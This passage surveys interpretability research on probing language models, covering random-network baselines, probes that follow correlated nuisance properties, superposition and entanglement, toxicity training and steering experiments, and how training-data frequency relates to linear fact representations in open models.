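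In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers on Wikipedia articles and tested whether probes could find who did what to whom in a sentence. They ran the same test on untrained networks of the same design. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct answer, probes scored 24 to 26 on the untrained networks and 36 to 45 on the trained ones. Probes on the untrained networks therefore reached more than half the score of those on each trained network.

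They also divided this gap by the gap between the untrained network and a model fully retrained for the task. For the largest model,

(44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 0.47

and for the smallest it was 0.60. But the smaller model had not learned more. Its gap over the untrained network was 12.1 points, compared with 18.6 for the larger one, and its ratio was higher only because retraining helped it less. An auditor who saw only the ratios would put the models in the wrong order.

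A single untrained network may also score unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead fish, proposes comparing a model with many randomised copies. If k of B copies score at least as high as the trained model, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

For each layer of BERT, the test compared a probe for whether a film review was positive or negative with probes on 100 copies, which makes the smallest possible p-value about 0.01. The probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the results were distinguishable only at the middle layers.

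The experiment does not establish that BERT failed to learn sentiment. It used only 1,000 sentences, so it may have missed a real difference, and BERT's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers.

The choice of what to randomise also matters. In the same paper's test of whether Pythia-160m represents where places are, the random copies kept the trained model's word vectors. A linear probe on these vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. It explained about 38 per cent after the vectors had passed through random layers, and only somewhat more after the trained layers. This is a fair test of what the layers add, but the vectors are themselves trained, so a copy that keeps them can't stand in for a model that never learned geography. To support a claim of absence, the tester has to randomise the vectors too.

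Shuffling the labels is the easiest control, but it can't replace a comparison with an untrained network. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, found that every concept in its data passed a shuffling test easily. The concepts varied smoothly from point to point and the shuffled versions did not, so a probe could pass the test even on a random network, which computes many smooth functions. The study therefore required each result to beat the 95th percentile of scores from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, which look for interpretable features without labels, can also get similar scores on trained and random networks.

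### Present but not needed

Probing an untrained network shows what a probe can find before the network has learned anything. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested what a probe can find in a network trained on data where the property is no help. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 70,000 pairs selected from a standard dataset. Both sentences in each pair had a past-tense main verb, so telling past from present could not help the models. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

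They then probed both groups for tense, using sentences in the past and the present. Probes scored 78 to 83 per cent on the past-only models and 80 to 83 per cent on the comparison models. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Results were similar when the probes tested whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. The words that carried the property differed between the probes' training and test sentences, so the probes can't have succeeded by memorising those words.

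Most of the information seems to have come from the word vectors that all these models started from, which other researchers had trained on general text containing both tenses. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the scores fell to between 61 and 71 per cent, again with little difference between the two groups. Some or all of the remaining information may also be present in an untrained network.

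They also built an artificial task in which a model compared the first letters of two strings. Half of the strings had a "c" inserted at a random later position, which had no bearing on the answer. Probes still detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower for models with smaller activations. A model with spare capacity may retain details of its input that it doesn't need.

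A successful probe on a filtered model therefore doesn't prove that the filter failed. The concept may be decodable even if representing it didn't help the model predict the filtered text. It may also come from a component that someone else trained on unfiltered text, so an auditor should ask how every part of the model was trained.

Ravichander and colleagues add that "a negative result here can be more meaningful than a positive one". A model can't rely on a property that isn't in its activations at all. But a failed probe does not establish that the property is absent, for the reasons given in the last section.

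### Probes that follow a correlated property

The property that a probe follows may not be the one its labels name. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example. Let T be 1 if a review praises a restaurant's service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. N is the *nuisance*, a property that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. Consider two scores:

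s₁ = T  and  s₂ = T + 0.8N

Reviews that praise the service get 1 or 1.8 on the second score, and the others get 0 or 0.8. Any threshold between 0.8 and 1 separates the two groups, so both scores have perfect accuracy. But if someone rewrites only the sentence about the food, the second score moves by 0.8.

Klein's measure of nuisance sensitivity is based on such edits:

CF_N = (average change in score when only N changes) / (average gap in score between the two classes of T)

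It is 0 for the first score and 0.8 for the second. Klein computed it for probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 7 and 9 billion parameters. In each setting, Klein used 70 standard linear probes that differed in layer, method and strength of regularisation. In the main condition, target and nuisance agreed in 90 per cent of the probe's training texts. People wrote the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the rest. Klein kept an edit only if two language models accepted it. The table covers the probes that an equivalence test, like the one described in the last section, could not separate from the most accurate probe by more than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

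| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitivity, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Writing in the first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

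With Qwen, changing a reviewer's opinion of the food shifted the predictions of some of the best "service" probes most of the way toward the opposite opinion of the service. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to such changes. Across settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38.

The main cause was the probe's training data. In ordinary product reviews, first-person writing is unrelated to negativity, but probes became sensitive to it when Klein's sampling made the two correlated. When target and nuisance were uncorrelated in the training texts, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in every setting except the restaurant reviews. There, the model's directions for food and service were similar, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, and Qwen's sensitivity was still as high as 0.28.

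A tester can also choose a better probe without any edited texts. For restaurant reviews with Qwen, choosing the probe that did best on texts where target and nuisance disagreed, instead of the most accurate probe overall, reduced the sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54. The sensitivity fell to 0.34 when the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the nuisance direction. Each change lowered accuracy by about 0.01 or less.

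Another test probed for toxicity, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance variable. Under the same 90 per cent correlation, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Klein considers the edits in this test less reliable, because swapping one group for another often changed what a comment claimed. But the ranking doesn't depend on the edits, and it shows how a model that has learned only to recognise certain groups could appear to have learned toxicity.

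### Which controls bear on absence

Control tasks and shuffled labels are mainly useful for testing claims that a model has a concept, because they catch probes that succeed too easily. They are less useful for testing claims that a model lacks a concept, which rest on a probe failing. Still, if a probe can learn random word labels from a model's activations but can't detect toxicity, it at least had the capacity and data to learn something. A positive control is better evidence, since learning random labels shows only that the probe can recognise words.

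A comparison with an untrained network is directly relevant to whether a model lacks a concept, but the untrained network is too weak a baseline. A model trained on text with abusive sentences filtered out can still learn grammar, topics and the names of social groups, which give a toxicity probe more information than random weights do. The probe can therefore do better on the filtered model than on its untrained copy even if the filtered model lacks the concept. If the probe does no better, that is some evidence that the concept is absent, provided that a positive control succeeded and the sample was large enough.

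Without nuisance controls, a tester may mistake a learned nuisance for the concept and reject a true claim of absence. The tester may also accept a false one. If mentions of certain groups let a probe score 95 per cent on both the filtered model and the reference model, toxicity itself can hardly make the scores differ, and the two models will look equivalent. Balancing the nuisance in the probe's training and test texts reduces both problems, but only for nuisances the tester has thought of. A reference model trained on the same text without the concept would also have learned the nuisances the tester missed.

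## Training experiments that vary how much of a concept the model sees

If a model's representation of a concept changed predictably with the amount of training text about it, a tester could use a probe's result to infer how much of that text the model had seen. Researchers have looked for such a pattern by training series of models that differ mainly in how much of a concept the data contains. These experiments are based partly on the theory that a model has too few dimensions to represent everything separately, so it may crowd rare concepts together or leave them out.

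### Which features a model leaves out

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this competition in a very small network. Its input is a list x of n features, each of which is zero much of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h of only m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

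ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction for feature i. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighting each feature's error by an importance I_i, which stands for how much the feature would help a real model with its task.

When a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number it represented depended on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is zero. When all the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

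The reason is a trade-off that is easiest to see without the ReLU, where the loss is roughly

L ≈ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum penalizes leaving features out, and the second penalizes interference between overlapping directions. In this linear case, representing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile. The ReLU can make it worthwhile because it removes negative interference whenever only one feature is active, and sparse features are seldom active together.

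*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version with exact conditions for when features can share dimensions. The most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between can share only if their kurtosis (a measure of how much a distribution is dominated by rare large values) is above 3. A yes-or-no feature meets that condition when it is present in fewer than about 21 per cent of inputs, which is surely true of most concepts in a general collection of text.

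Whether a model represents a feature also depends on how rare that feature is compared with the others. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, and varied the frequency of one of them. As it became rarer, the other four directions moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to one in which the other four directions formed two opposite pairs and the rare feature's direction shrank to zero. The gain from representing a feature falls in proportion to its frequency, but the other features interfere with it whenever they are active.

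In this network a feature is either represented or absent, and it switches between the two at a threshold frequency. Nobody can calculate that threshold for a language model, since it depends on the concept's importance, the number of dimensions and the number of competing features. Training also often misses the best solution. Elhage and colleagues had to fit each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss, so of two models trained on the same data, one could represent a concept and the other lack it.

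Rare features may also be represented in a form that is harder to read. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that a similar network with little superposition represents only the most frequent features, while one with strong superposition represents many more, along overlapping directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a test on words in a network with 800 dimensions, in which the 522 most frequent words were linearly recoverable and another 4,073 were recoverable only by a non-linear decoder.

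Shi and colleagues warn that a low linear score does not show that a concept is absent, but this applies mainly to testers who score a linear readout by the variance it explains. In their example, two features, each present with probability p, share a single dimension, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder reads both correctly unless both are present, when h is zero. When p is 5 per cent, the decoder explains about 95 per cent of the variance in each feature, whereas no linear readout explains more than half. But a linear probe for a yes-or-no concept applies a threshold, and the rule "h is above 0.5" classifies the first feature correctly 99.75 per cent of the time.

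### Entanglement in an artificial language

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues asked whether a rare feature's direction becomes more distinct as the model sees more of it. They defined the *entanglement* of feature i as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's direction:

E_i = max_{j≠i} |v_i · v_j|

where every v has length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has an entanglement of 0. If its direction is the exact opposite of another's, the entanglement is 1, because any change to one feature then changes the other as well.

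Li and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, each of which repeats four tokens in a fixed order. One chain might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D, so the model has to identify which chain produced the sequence to predict the next token. Each chain produces four distinct sequences, and they counted each sequence as a feature, for a total of 12. The model's activations had only four numbers, so the directions for the 12 features had to overlap.

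The Welch bound gives the least possible overlap. Among N directions in M dimensions, at least one pair has an absolute cosine similarity of

√( (N − M) / (M(N − 1)) )

or more. For 12 features in 4 dimensions this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Li and colleagues treat 0.43 as a minimum for the average entanglement, although the formula strictly limits only the largest. No arrangement reaches it here, because all 12 directions would have to be at equal angles to each other, and four dimensions have room for at most six such lines. But one can come close. Take all the directions with two non-zero entries of equal size, such as (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. There are 12 of them, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0, 0.5 or −0.5, so every feature has an entanglement of 0.5.

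The trained models were far from this. The common features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The features of the under-represented chain started higher, and their entanglement fell sharply towards 0.8 as the researchers drew more training sequences from that chain. They trained ten models on each dataset, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance in a few training runs.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.8 suggests that lack of space is not the only cause of overlap. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish "incidental" interference, where a model packs unrelated features together to save space, from "structural" interference, where features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are. The 12 sequences are closely related, since they use the same four tokens and each chain produces four of the sequences. If a concept's direction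 overlaps with another, a tester therefore can't assume that the concept was rare in the training data.

Entanglement also can't show that a feature is absent. The measure uses directions of length 1, so it discards the differences in length that separate represented features from missing ones in the network of Elhage and colleagues. Training a probe always produces a direction, even for a concept the model never learned, so researchers can compute an entanglement value for that concept too.

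Results from four dimensions are also a poor guide to a language model. With a million features in 1,024 dimensions, the Welch lower bound on the largest overlap between any two feature directions is only about 0.03. A shortage of dimensions alone would not force a rare concept to share its direction with any single other concept, though many small overlaps can still add up.

### Adding 4chan posts to the training text

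Li and colleagues next tried the idea on toxicity, training models with the same design as Olmo-1B, a small open language model. Every training mixture contained the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, a large collection of filtered web text. The researchers added 4chan posts in steps of 5 per cent, up to 25 per cent, and trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture.

Li and colleagues probed the models with ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about 13 demographic groups, using people's judgements of whether each statement was toxic. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads (components that carry information from one token position to another), 16 in each of its 24 layers. They trained a linear probe on each head's activations at the last token of 8,960 texts, keeping a fifth of the texts for testing. They compared only the two extremes, the models trained with no 4chan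 text and with 25 per cent. Average accuracy was higher for the model with 4chan text, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. That model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate.

For a second comparison, the researchers trained probes on each layer's activations, took the probe direction from the most accurate layer, and listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to it. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4-only model and 11 for the other. The first list includes "hate" and "fool", and the second "stupid" and "mock". An exact test on 6 out of 50 against 11 out of 50 gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the counts alone are weak evidence of a difference. Both lists also contain names for groups of people, so the probes may partly detect mentions of groups, as Klein's toxicity probes did.

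The largest differences appeared when the researchers steered the models. While each model was writing, they shifted the activations of 30 selected heads along the probe directions towards less toxic text. An automatic rater then scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The table also gives each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages its general ability.

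| Steering | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic, at least up to a share of 20 per cent. With steering, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10 per cent, then rose again, though it stayed below the level of the steered C4-only model. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the 10 per cent model reduced toxicity more than strong steering of the C4-only model, and at a lower loss.

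The 10 per cent model's advantage was much smaller on a second set of prompts. It scored 20.1 for toxicity with a loss of 2.65, while the C4-only model could reach 20.4 with a loss of 2.72. Medium and strong steering also raised the loss about twice as much in the 10 per cent model. If that model's toxicity direction overlapped less with other features, steering should have had fewer side effects, unless the same nominal strength moved its activations further.

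Some of the benefit does not depend on probe directions. Li and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Afterwards, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the C4-only model, 27.5 for the model with 10 per cent 4chan text, and lowest, at 26.9, for the model with 15 per cent. So the models seem to have learned something from the 4chan text that could be used in later training.

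### Did the C4-only model lack the concept?

Li and colleagues describe toxicity as less entangled in the Olmo-1B models trained on more 4chan text, but they measured entanglement only in the artificial language. For Olmo-1B they had probe accuracies, lists of tokens and the effects of steering. A probe can become more accurate without entanglement changing, for instance if the model represents the concept more strongly. They point out that nobody knows how many features a real model has, but a researcher could still measure how much the toxicity direction overlaps with the directions for a chosen list of other concepts.

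The result most relevant to absence is that probes on the C4-only model were, on average, only about one point less accurate than probes on a model trained on several billion tokens of 4chan. An auditor who used the 3-point margin from the earlier example would have declared the two models equivalent.

One explanation is that the C4-only model had also learned about toxicity. Li and colleagues call C4 both "completely clean" and "(almost) pure". As with Beam, even a small share of missed text would amount to millions of tokens. The C4-only model also continued ToxiGen prompts with text that scored 41 for toxicity, and strong steering halved that score. By the earlier definition of use, the model seems to use its toxicity direction when it writes. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also steered it along random directions.

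Alternatively, the probes may have relied on group names and other features that any model of English would represent. Li and colleagues report no scores for an untrained network or a text classifier, so it is unclear how much of the C4-only model's score reflects a learned concept of toxicity.

It is also unclear whether toxicity made the difference. Besides abuse, 4chan posts contain slang, political argument and a particular tone. The model with 25 per cent 4chan text also trained on 25.7 billion tokens, 28 per cent more than the C4-only model. Style is a less likely explanation because ToxiGen's statements are not forum posts, but a model that has read billions of tokens of argument about ethnic and religious groups may represent those groups more distinctly. Elhage and colleagues also found that a network short of space may merge two features that always occur together into one direction.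 If most of the abuse in a model's training text is written in 4chan's style, its toxicity direction may partly represent that style. Adding the same number of tokens from a well-moderated forum would be a useful control.

Two training runs per mixture is a very small sample. Assuming the probe comparison used both runs of each kind, a difference of 0.9 points would be significant at the 5 per cent level only if the standard deviation of average accuracy between runs was less than about 0.2 points. Testing 384 heads doesn't make up for having so few runs, because all the heads in a model come from the same run.

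Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with some of the same features in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some models saw only text rated as safe. Others also saw rewritten versions of harmful text, either from the start of training or from 20 or 60 per cent of the way through. The rewriting kept the information but explained why the behaviour was harmful, and turned the worst material into requests followed by refusals. The researchers then trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web pages.

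Across five training runs, earlier exposure made the two kinds of page only slightly easier to separate. The effect was clearer when the harmful text also contained a special tag that the model had to learn to predict. The tag in effect labels the text as harmful, so learning to predict it gives the model direct practice in telling the two kinds apart. An explicit label may therefore strengthen a concept's direction more than extra examples do. Sam and colleagues used rewritten text, so they did not test the effect of raw abuse. Still, in both experiments a model trained without the harmful text was almost as easy to probe as one trained with it.

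O'Brien and colleagues notice a similar contrast in behaviour. Filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge, but not against toxicity. The difference between stored facts and categories may explain this. A model can piece together much of what makes a text toxic from insults in novels, news reports about racism and ordinary words for contempt, but it can't piece together a laboratory procedure in the same way.

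The experiments also did not test the doses most relevant to a filtered model. The smallest dose of 4chan text, 5 per cent, was about a billion tokens, whereas a good filter might let through a thousandth of that or less. If a model learns nothing of toxicity below some threshold, that threshold probably lies in this untested range, and finding it would require training many models on very small doses. Researchers studying factual relations can avoid this training by counting how often each fact occurs in the training text of an open model.

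### Variety as well as amount

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, instead varied how many combinations a concept appeared in. They trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. Each model was trained on 100,000 examples in total, drawn from 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 80 per cent of the distinct commands. A model at 4 per cent therefore saw each of its commands about 20 times as often as a model at 80 per cent. All the models saw "jump" many times, but those trained on fewer commands saw it in far fewer combinations.

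To get a direction for each word, the researchers averaged the activations at that word over many commands. In a model trained on 8 per cent of the commands, the directions clustered by role, with actions such as "jump" and "walk" in one group and modifiers such as "left" and "twice" in another. At 80 per cent they were spread more evenly. Lu and colleagues then scored each command for interference among the words it combines:

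CI = max_i (1/k) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

where a₁ to a_k are the directions for the command's k words. Entanglement compares a feature with every other feature, but this score counts only the features that the model has to handle together. Commands with higher scores produced more errors. This held in every model whose accuracy was neither very low nor nearly perfect, and tests ruled out command length and how often words occur together as explanations.

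The models with low coverage had learned "jump", but its direction lay close to those of other actions. A poorly separated direction can therefore result from a narrow range of training examples as well as from too few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar with stored facts. Probes could read these facts early in the text only if the model had been trained on several differently worded biographies of each person.

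This matters for filtered models because the examples that slip through a filter are probably atypical. A filter for sexual content may let through medical advice and court reports but hardly any explicit stories. A model trained on the filtered data might represent sex as closely tied to medicine and law, and a probe trained on explicit stories could miss that representation. Testers should therefore also train and test probes on the kinds of text the filter lets through.

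Lu and colleagues also tested their score on ordinary language models, where the activations clustered by type of prompt and these clusters largely determined the cosine similarities. This is an obstacle to measuring entanglement in a model such as Olmo-1B. The researchers had to subtract each cluster's average before comparing directions. With that correction, interference between two facts predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would fail a question that combined them. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. The evidence is correlational, because they did not change the overlap and measure the effect on errors.

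### Removing the most influential examples

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) removed training data in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, and probed them for the concept of a snake and the concept of an edge between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background.

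Konz and colleagues used a method called TRAK to estimate how much each training image had contributed to a probe's predictions. They removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images with the highest scores, trained new classifiers on the remaining images, and trained new probes on those classifiers. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept. They concluded that a network learns a concept from many examples, each of which contributes a little.

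The snake result doesn't show that a probe can find snakes in a network that has never seen one, because many snake photographs may have stayed in the training set. The set contained only about 2,200 of them, and the researchers removed 10,000 images, but they chose those images by estimated influence, whatever they showed. They also trained the new probes on the original set of snake pictures, including any they had removed from the classifiers' training data.

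The result for edges is even weaker. The probe's test set had only 20 images, so each image counted for 5 percentage points, and Konz and colleagues attribute the identical scores to the set's small size. Almost every photograph also contains edges, so removing 10,000 photographs would hardly have reduced the classifier's exposure to the concept.

Even so, the snake experiment suggests how a concept could survive filtering. When Konz and colleagues restricted the snake probe to a few numbers in each activation, nearly all the images with the highest or lowest influence had a honeycomb-like texture that resembled scales. The probe may depend on a texture detector that the classifier can learn from pictures of other things. A filter that removes only the most obvious examples of a concept would leave that detector intact. To find out whether a classifier can lack the concept of a snake, an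 experimenter would have to train a new one without any images of snakes and compare it with the original using the same probe.

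## Open models whose training text can be counted

The developers of a few open models have also published the training text, so researchers can compare a model's activations for facts that the text mentions often with its activations for rare ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) did this with OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and with GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet).

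### A linear map from subject to object

When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its activation at the last token of the name, in a middle layer, already reflects much of what the model has learned about him. Call this activation s. The remaining layers use it to compute o, the last-layer activation from which the model chooses the next word. This computation is highly non-linear, but Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a single linear formula approximates it for most subjects. The formula is a *linear relational embedding*:

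o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W describes how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model for eight example subjects and averaged the results. The constant b is the average of o − Ws over these examples. W tends to underestimate the size of the changes, and the factor β corrects for this. Unlike a probe, the formula is not trained on labels, so it is less able to memorise answers.

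Researchers score the formula in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the formula gives the same first token as the full model. The comparison is with the model's own answer, which may be wrong. *Causality* measures how often researchers can use the formula in reverse to change the model's answer. Suppose they want the model to give Miles Davis the instrument of Cat Stevens, a guitarist. If o′ is the last-layer activation for Cat Stevens, they add

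Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the activation for Miles Davis and check whether the model now answers "guitar". If the activations were single numbers, with W = 2, o = 7 for the trumpet and o′ = 11 for the guitar, they would add 2 to s. For real activations they use an approximate inverse that ignores the directions in which W has little effect, because the exact inverse would amplify noise.

Merullo and colleagues relied mainly on causality, because faithfulness can be misleadingly high when a model gives the same answer to almost everything, as it often does early in training.

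Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, and almost half had a faithfulness above 60 per cent. But no linear method they tried exceeded 6 per cent for the chief executives of companies, even though GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. They suggest that the set of possible names may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

When a relation does have a good formula, the formula can recover facts missing from the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues took facts that GPT-J otherwise got right and wrote 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood about them, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. The model's top prediction was the correct answer in only 2 per cent of cases. The formulas, applied to the activations at the last mention of the subject, ranked the correct answer first in 54 per cent.

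### Counting the facts

OLMo's developers published enough detail for Merullo and colleagues to reconstruct the batches of text the models were trained on, about 2 trillion tokens. They searched the batches for 10,488 subjects and objects, which took 900 processors about a day, and counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. They had no record of the batches for GPT-J, so they counted co-occurrences in whole documents instead. The two methods gave very similar counts for OLMo.

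These counts only approximate how often the text stated each fact. A sequence can mention Miles Davis and a trumpet without connecting them, and a search for his full name misses passages that call him "Miles" or "the bandleader". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled about 400 million mentions of people, places and things in the English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and compared searches using these labels with searches by name. As searches returned more passages, more than 97 per cent of those found with the labels were still correct, while the share for searches by name fell to as little as 27 per cent.

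Gottesman and colleagues also trained 12 small models on the labelled text. The models correctly answered 66 per cent of questions about entities that often appeared together, but only 7.4 per cent of all questions. During training, they learned more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones, but also forgot more of the frequent ones. A high count therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model still has a fact.

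### Frequency and linear structure

Across 24 factual relations, Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a relation's causality score and the average number of co-occurrences of its subjects and objects. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

Relations consistently had causality scores above 0.9 when their average co-occurrence count was above a threshold of about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues checked the OLMo models at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Relations that passed the threshold early in training were very likely to have a good linear formula by then.

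A relation can also have a good formula below the threshold. The paper's abstract allows for this, but its conclusion states that frequencies below the threshold "will not yield LREs" (linear relational embeddings). Only the abstract's version is reliable. The evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained the models with particular facts added or removed.

A later paper, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker relationship across 28 relations in the newer OLMo-3-7B. Co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46, and the frequency of the object alone correlated more strongly, at 0.57. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, correlated ranks, and counted whole documents.

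The researchers found a better predictor that uses no information about the relation. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and used a linear approximation to list the words the model was most ready to produce about France. Then they checked how high the model's answer to a specific question, such as the name of the capital, ranked in that list. Across relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. A linear formula therefore seems to work best for facts that are prominent in the model's representation of the subject, though the model may also have learned less prominent ones.

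### Known facts with weak linear structure

Merullo and colleagues found, for example, that OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time when its prompt included five examples. The causality score for the same relation was only 44 per cent. On average, each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times in the training text. An auditor who used causality to measure the model's knowledge would have underestimated it by about half.

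The model may have worked out some of these answers from the names. The dataset includes stars such as "rho01 Cnc", where Cnc is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. A model that has learned the abbreviations can name the constellation without having stored anything about the star. Such names are also ambiguous. When Rohweder and colleagues applied their neutral prompt to "rho01 Cnc", the top words included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. This confusion may partly explain the low causality score.

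That explanation doesn't work for GPT-J and the chief executives, since a company's name seldom indicates who runs it. Rohweder and colleagues found the same pattern within a single relation. They chose 22 countries for which OLMo-3-7B correctly named both the capital and the largest city. The linear formula reproduced the capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 they had added, which appear less often in text. The model had named all 22 capitals correctly, so the difference was in how it represented them.

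A model's causality score for a relation can also be higher than its accuracy. At one point in training, OLMo-7B's causality score for matching foods to countries was 65 per cent, while its accuracy was only 42 per cent. Merullo and colleagues also found that they could calculate the formula just as well from examples the model got wrong as from examples it got right. The formula describes how the model gets from a subject to an answer of the right kind, whether or not that answer is true. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that, across 15 relations and four models, the more linear a relation was, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining to give one, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

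### Estimating frequency from the model

Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse inference, from a language model's internal structure to its training text. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a term had appeared in that text. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the log probability it gave to the correct answer. The other also used faithfulness, causality and two related scores. They tested both versions on relations left out of the forest's training.

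Within OLMo-7B, the version with the linear scores estimated the frequency of about 70 per cent of objects to within a factor of ten. Its typical error was a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 for the version without those scores.

They then applied estimators trained on OLMo to GPT-J, which is closer to the position of someone studying an open-weight model whose training text is secret. Estimates from the linear scores were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65 per cent of objects, compared with 42 per cent for log probabilities and 31 per cent for always guessing the average. In the opposite direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, the linear scores reached only 49 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for guessing the average.

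Co-occurrences were much harder to predict. The estimate for GPT-J was within a factor of ten in 76 per cent of cases, but most of these counts are close together, so guessing the average achieved 57 per cent. For OLMo, the estimate achieved 68 per cent and guessing the average achieved 67 per cent. The method therefore gives some idea of how often the training text mentioned Paris, but very little idea of how often it mentioned Paris together with France.

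Individual estimates can be far out. These examples come from the test on GPT-J, and the counts are for the object alone.

| Subject | Object | Estimated count | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |
| Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
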